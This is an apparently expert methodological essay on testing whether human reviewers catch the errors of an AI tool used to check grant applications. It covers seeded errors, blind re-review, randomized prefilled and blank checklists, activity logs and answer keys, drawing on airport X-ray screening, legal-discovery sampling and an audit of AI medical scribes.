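Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine isn't enough to test whether they catch the remaining errors. If one cleared item in 1,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to correct in 1,000 cleared items (about 13 applications). Over a whole scheme, the count shows how many errors reviewers caught, but not how many they missed.

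Agreement with the AI is an even worse measure of whether reviewers catch errors, because copying raises it. In the Portuguese business-grant scheme, the similarity between AI and reviewer summaries rose from 0.77 to 0.99 after reviewers began using the tool. They could have scored 1 by pasting in its text without reading it.

A more useful baseline from the same scheme comes from 764 past applications that reviewers had handled without AI. The model's answers matched the reviewers' decisions about 70% of the time on whether an activity was valid and how to classify it. If agreement rose to 99% once reviewers could see the model's answers, the office would mainly learn that reviewers had started to follow the model.

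According to research that Beck and colleagues cite, errors in prefilled work tend to be more systematic than the errors people make unaided, so a second reviewer who sees the same prefilled checklist adds little.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the office places in a checklist to see whether the reviewer catches it. In ICO's *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator suggests something similar, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. For ReClaim, it could work like this:

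1. Staff choose an application in which the machine flagged a real defect, such as the €1,254 invoice behind a €1,323 claim, and confirm that the defect is genuine.
2. They change the item to what the machine would have displayed if it had missed the defect: two matching amounts and "No Verification Needed".
3. The reviewer handles the application as usual.
4. Before any decision goes out, the software records whether the reviewer objected and restores the flag.

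The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch estimates their catch rate. Each seeded error uses a real document with a real defect that the machine found, and only the machine's entry is changed so that it wrongly shows no defect. Defects that the machine can find may also be easier for people to find, so the office should add some that the machine missed, which it can collect from audits.

The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *E*, the usual formula for a 95% interval is:

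*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²

With a catch rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is about 61. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples *n* to about 246.

The formula assumes that results are independent, but a careless reviewer will miss several seeds. The design effect used for fields from one application also applies here, with *ρ* now measuring how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. The table shows how many seeds give as much information as 61 independent ones.

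| Seeds per reviewer | Total seeds if *ρ* = 0.02 | Total seeds if *ρ* = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 66 | 86 |
| 10 | 73 | 117 |
| 20 | 85 | 178 |

Giving a few seeds to many reviewers is therefore better than giving many seeds to a few. Beck and colleagues used a design effect of 1.25 to plan their emissions experiment, based on earlier work with the same tables. That design effect would raise the number of seeds needed from 61 to 77.

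If the office tests all its reviewers, differences between them add less to the margin of error, but the office still has to weight each reviewer's result by workload. In the business-grant scheme, two of the eight reviewers handled 494 of the 764 past applications, so a simple average across the eight would be a poor measure of how often reviewers catch errors in a typical application.

### Fake threats in airport X-rays

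Airports have used seeded errors for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

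The scores were a less reliable measure of how many real threats get through. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the fakes, rising to about 90% by the last year and a half. Some of the gap may come from how the airport set up the covert tests. The odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so a catch rate depends on the test items as well as the people tested.

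The score may have risen because screeners became more skilled or because they came to recognise some of the fakes. Each of the airport's two image libraries held about 1,000 fakes, and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. A grant office should use each seed only once per reviewer and retire it before colleagues start talking about it.

The airport data also show that scoring individuals takes many fakes. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, took 93 fakes per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. For decisions that affect a person's job, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 fakes per screener.

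A grant office is unlikely to seed that many errors, since 100 for each of 40 reviewers would mean 4,000. It would learn almost nothing about an individual reviewer from a handful of seeds, because someone who catches 80% of errors will catch all of the first five about a third of the time. But an office that wants one catch rate for the whole team would lose little precision by testing the same reviewers repeatedly, since the same data imply a *ρ* of only about 0.01 to 0.02.

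The airport's system recorded only whether screeners caught the fakes, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. A grant office should therefore also count how often reviewers object to sound items that the machine cleared.

### Realism, frequency and harm

Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 projected images. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Only the odd angles made threats easier to find. Without them, the airport's miss rate on projected threats would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

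That is a small bias, and checklists should be easier to fake than X-rays because the same software can write the seeded and real entries, giving them the same layout and wording. The content of the seeded error matters more. In the emissions experiment, people noticed garbled numbers far more often than plausible ones that the rules exclude, so an office that seeds only garbled numbers will overestimate its catch rate.

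The frequency of planted errors is a bigger problem. Airports often show screeners fake threats, partly to keep them alert, and at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the fakes appeared in 2.9% of images. If a grant office planted errors in 2.9% of cleared items and only one in 1,000 had a real error, reviewers would see about 29 planted errors for every real one. The test would then measure how carefully people review when they expect to find mistakes.

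In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in routine work than in the later session.

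A grant office can copy the slow version. ReClaim would have about six million cleared items, and at an error rate of one in 1,000, about 6,000 of them would be wrong. Adding 120 seeded errors would raise that number by 2%, which nobody would notice.

Reviewers may still become more careful if they know that seeds exist. The airport's screeners knew, and secret tests of staff could damage trust. An office can tell reviewers about the seeds and keep using them for as long as the scheme runs, so that any extra care is part of normal work. A one-week test would show only how reviewers behave during that week.

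Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only encounter fake threats may think a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake. Likewise, a reviewer who learns that an item is not a seed might drop a valid objection to it. The software should therefore reveal whether an item is a seed only after the reviewer has finished with it.

Seeds left in the file can harm applicants and the scheme. A hidden flag could lead to a wrong payment, and an invented flag could get a sound claim refused. The software should hold every decision on a seeded application until it has restored the true entry and a reviewer has looked at the item again. The office should also check each day that it has removed as many seeds as it used.

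This would have been difficult for ReClaim, because an outside company ran the evaluation platform, which limited what the developers could build into it. Without that company's help, the office could still use copies of old applications under invented names. These copies can never lead to a payment.

### Blind re-review of cleared items

Seeds measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. To find out how many errors there are, someone has to recheck ordinary items without seeing the machine's answer:

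1. After the first reviewer's decision but before payment, the software draws a random sample of the items that the machine cleared, including any that the reviewer overruled.
2. A second reviewer receives the form and the documents, but neither the AI's entry nor the first reviewer's decision, and judges each item.
3. Other staff settle any disagreements.

The share of sampled items found to be defective estimates the error rate among cleared items. The share of those defects that the first reviewer had already corrected is the catch rate for the machine's real mistakes.

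This test needs a large sample. If 0.1% of cleared items are wrong, the office has to recheck about 30,000 items to find 30 errors. With 30 errors, it could estimate the error rate as between 0.07% and 0.14%, and an 80% catch rate to within about 14 points. Narrowing that margin to 10 points would require rechecking about 61,000 items. At two minutes each, 30,000 items take 1,000 hours. Taking only one item from each application avoids clustering, but the reviewer then has to open a new file for every item.

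An office can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects errors. In the earlier example, blurry scans contained 10% of the defects but accounted for 64% of the machine's wrong clearances. If they also contained 10% of the cleared items, about 0.7% of those items would be wrongly cleared, and the office would need to sample about 4,400 of them to find 30 errors. It must then weight the results to match the actual mix of documents.

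US courts have experience with this kind of sampling. In legal discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents, and the parties often use software to discard the rest. A court order by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, sets out how to test the result when a party has used such software. The party draws three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review identified as relevant
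- 500 that a human reviewer marked as not relevant
- 2,000 that the software excluded, so that nobody read them

The party mixes all 3,000 together and removes any sign of where each came from. A lawyer who knows the case then judges them without seeing the earlier decisions. This lawyer may have worked on the original review.

The results give an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found. Suppose the review identified 20,000 documents as relevant, and the lawyer agrees on 450 of the 500 sampled. The review then found about 18,000 relevant documents. If human reviewers rejected 30,000 documents and a sample of 500 contains 25 relevant ones, they missed about 1,500. If the software excluded 500,000 and a sample of 2,000 contains ten relevant ones, it missed about 2,500. Estimated recall is 18,000 ÷ 22,000, or 82%.

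Under Gilbert's order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties also consider whether the missed documents are important or repeat what they already have. Among the errors its reviewers missed, a grant office could similarly separate grants to households that never qualified from €69 overpayments.

The sample sizes would be too small for a grant office, though. It would expect to find only about two errors in 2,000 cleared items. Finding exactly two would be consistent with anything from about 700 to 22,000 wrongly cleared items in the whole scheme.

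People can easily misread such a small sample, as a 2023 patent dispute shows. According to Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius checked 2,397 of the 590,706 documents that its search had discarded and found two relevant ones. That rate is only 0.08%, but it implies that nearly 500 relevant documents remained, when the search had produced only 54.

The other side then proposed a more specific search, which found 28 more documents, all of them relevant. None of the 28 had been in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, thought this significant, but a sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Random samples show roughly how many errors remain, while targeted searches are better at finding them. An office should use both, but exclude errors found by targeted searches from its estimate of the error rate.

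Favro also noted that the discarded set probably included hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case. These lowered the error rate without improving the search. An office could lower its error rate the same way by adding checks that no applicant ever fails.

Parties in legal discovery sometimes agree to stop searching if the rate falls below a limit such as 2%. In the hypothetical grant scheme, 2% of all items are defective, so a machine that cleared every item without reading it would have a rate of 2%, exactly at that limit.

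### Prefilled and blank checklists at random

To test whether the same reviewers would have done better without the AI, the office can randomly assign applications to a prefilled or a blank checklist. Seeded errors and audits don't show this. The AI processes both groups of applications, but reviewers see its output for only one. Staff who can't tell which checklist was used then judge which items were really defective.

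The Los Angeles trial assigned people to work with or without AI. If the office instead assigns applications to be reviewed with or without AI, every reviewer works both ways, and differences between reviewers largely cancel out. The office should assign whole applications rather than individual checklist items, because a single blank item in a prefilled checklist would attract attention.

This design can answer two questions, which require very different sample sizes. The first is whether reviewers find more defects overall with the machine's help. Suppose they find 80% on blank checklists and 96% on prefilled ones, because the machine flags 95% and reviewers catch a fifth of the rest. About 60 defects per group would usually be enough to detect that difference. At 1.6 defects per application, that means about 40 applications per group, or somewhat more after adjusting for clustering.

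A trial can also test whether reviewers over-rely on the machine when it is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of wrongly cleared items that reviewers catch, the office needs about 80 such items in each group. If one in 1,000 cleared items is wrong, that means about 1,070 applications per group, and someone has to check 160,000 cleared items across both groups to find the errors. A small trial can therefore show that the assistance helps on average but provide almost no evidence about over-reliance.

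Seeding lets the office answer the second question with about 160 applications, or 200 with a design effect of 1.25, instead of over 2,000. The office starts with applications in which staff have confirmed a defect that the machine flagged. It randomly gives half of them a prefilled checklist with that flag hidden, and the other half a blank checklist. Both groups contain the same kind of defect and differ only in what the machine appears to have found.

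Reviewers know which kind of checklist they have, so those with a blank one may be unusually careful, or they may be out of practice after months of using prefilled ones. To isolate the effect of the prefilled entries, the office has to give both groups the same time limit. It also has to repeat the test later, because habits may take months to change. Households whose cases are reviewed with a blank checklist might wait slightly longer, but they would get the same review everyone got before the office started using AI.

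### Logs of opened documents

Software can record whether a reviewer opened the document behind a cleared item, and for how long. This takes little effort and covers every application. The share of these documents that reviewers open is also an approximate upper limit on the catch rate, because reviewers will rarely notice an error without opening the document.

Logs are most useful when combined with seeded errors. Suppose reviewers in two offices both catch about 8% of them. In one office, reviewers open 10% of the documents and notice 77% of the errors in them. In the other, they open 80% and notice 10%. The first office needs to change which documents reviewers open, while the second needs better training or a clearer display of the evidence.

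Logs can also help distinguish rational inattention from automation bias by showing whether reviewers open more documents when a scan is poor or the sum is large.

But a reviewer may open a file without reading it. One invoice also serves several checks, so a reviewer who opens it for the date may never look at the amount. If managers start to reward opening files, reviewers will click on everything. Recording reasons as well helps, and the ICO suggests logging what reviewers considered in reaching a decision and what they did to challenge the AI.

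### Who decides what counts as an error

All of these tests except the logs need an answer key, the set of judgments that the office treats as correct. When errors are rare, a slightly overstrict second reviewer can greatly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose an audit of 30,000 cleared items contains 30 real defects, of which the first reviewers corrected 24. If the second reviewer also objects to just 0.1% of the sound items, that adds about 30 false defects, all of which the first reviewers rightly accepted. The measured catch rate is then 24 of 60, or 40%, instead of 80%.

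Someone therefore has to check the second reviewer's objections. An expert who is shown each objection and asked whether it is right may agree too readily.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a recent audit of medical notes drafted by AI scribes, had this problem. The scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note, which a clinician then signs. The audit used AI models to search 565 notes from three commercial scribes for errors, and two models tried to refute each important candidate error. This process confirmed 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

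Two clinicians then judged separate samples of the results. They did not know which candidates the models had confirmed and which they had rejected.

| Clinician | Confirmed findings judged genuine | Rejected candidates judged genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

Fox and colleagues acknowledge that this result could mean either that nearly all the candidates were real errors or that clinicians who are asked to check flags tend to accept them. The rejected candidates can't show which explanation is right, because the models rejected many of them as too minor or debatable, not because the note was correct. A grant office can test its own reviewers by mixing in invented objections to items that are known to be sound. If its experts uphold those objections too, the office should not trust their other verdicts.

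The instructions matter more than the choice of judge. Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same 1,295 candidate errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

Simple comparisons should be less sensitive to this than clinical notes. Under the strict instructions, the models confirmed 32% of alleged mistakes in doses and measurements, but only 6% of alleged omissions. In a quarter of the rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues sampled, the models had rejected the allegation because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. ReClaim has similar cases. If the housing licence is missing but another certificate gives its year, the office should decide before anyone starts judging whether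 that is a defect.

Experts will still disagree about some items. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians agreed only weakly about whether flagged errors in medical notes were real. The office should have two people judge each disputed item separately, with a third to break ties, and let them answer "unclear". It can then report the catch rate with and without the unclear items. If reviewers corrected 24 of 30 definite defects and two of ten unclear ones, the rate is 65% with the unclear items and 80% without them.

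The judges should be experienced staff who know the scheme's rules but had no part in building the tool. They have to look at the reviewer's final decision as well as the machine's output. Fox and colleagues counted errors in the scribes' drafts, so their figures don't show how many a clinician would catch before signing.

### A protocol for a scheme of ReClaim's size

For 80,000 applications and, say, 40 reviewers, an office could combine the four designs as follows:

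1. Write down what counts as a defect for each check, including how much difference between two addresses or names is acceptable.
2. Find 240 applications with a real defect that the machine flagged, concentrating on the three or four kinds of check where mistakes cost most. If 31% of flags are real defects, as in the earlier example, staff will have to examine about 780. ReClaim's machine processed every application in under three weeks, so most of this work could come early in the scheme.
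3. Randomly choose half of the 240 to appear with the flag hidden, and give the rest a blank checklist. Each reviewer gets three of each, spread over the whole scheme. Another 120 ordinary applications also get a blank checklist, so that it doesn't give the test away.
4. Draw one cleared item at random from each of 30,000 applications for blind re-review before payment.
5. Send the disagreements to two further judges. If the second reviewer wrongly objects to 1% of sound items, there will be about 330. Add 170 others, including sound items with invented objections.
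6. Log which documents reviewers open for every application, without using the logs to rank people.
7. Restore every hidden flag, and correct every error that the audit finds, before the office pays or refuses the claim.

If 0.1% of cleared items are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, the office can expect roughly this much precision:

| Part of the test | What it estimates | Likely precision |
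| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 hidden flags | Catch rate on known defects | ±8 points |
| 120 blank checklists, compared with the hidden flags | Over-reliance on those defects | ±12 points |
| 30,000 re-reviewed items | Wrongly cleared items in the scheme | 4,000 to 8,600 |
| The 30 or so errors among them | Catch rate on the machine's real mistakes | ±14 points |
| The six or so that reviewers accepted | Surviving errors in the scheme | 440 to 2,600 |

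The figures for the 240 test applications allow for a *ρ* of 0.1. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of the machine's real mistakes than of the hidden flags, the hidden flags were too easy to catch, and the office should rely on the audit.

If each re-reviewed item takes two minutes and each judgment on a flag or dispute takes three, the work would take just over 1,100 hours. At €30 an hour, that would cost about €34,000, compared with €6 million for rechecking every cleared item. The true cost would be higher, because blind reviewers have to find each document themselves and the software needs changes.

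The office can act on early results. If reviewers had caught only ten of the first 30 hidden defects, the true catch rate would very probably be below 55%. The office could then require reviewers to open the document for those checks on every remaining application.
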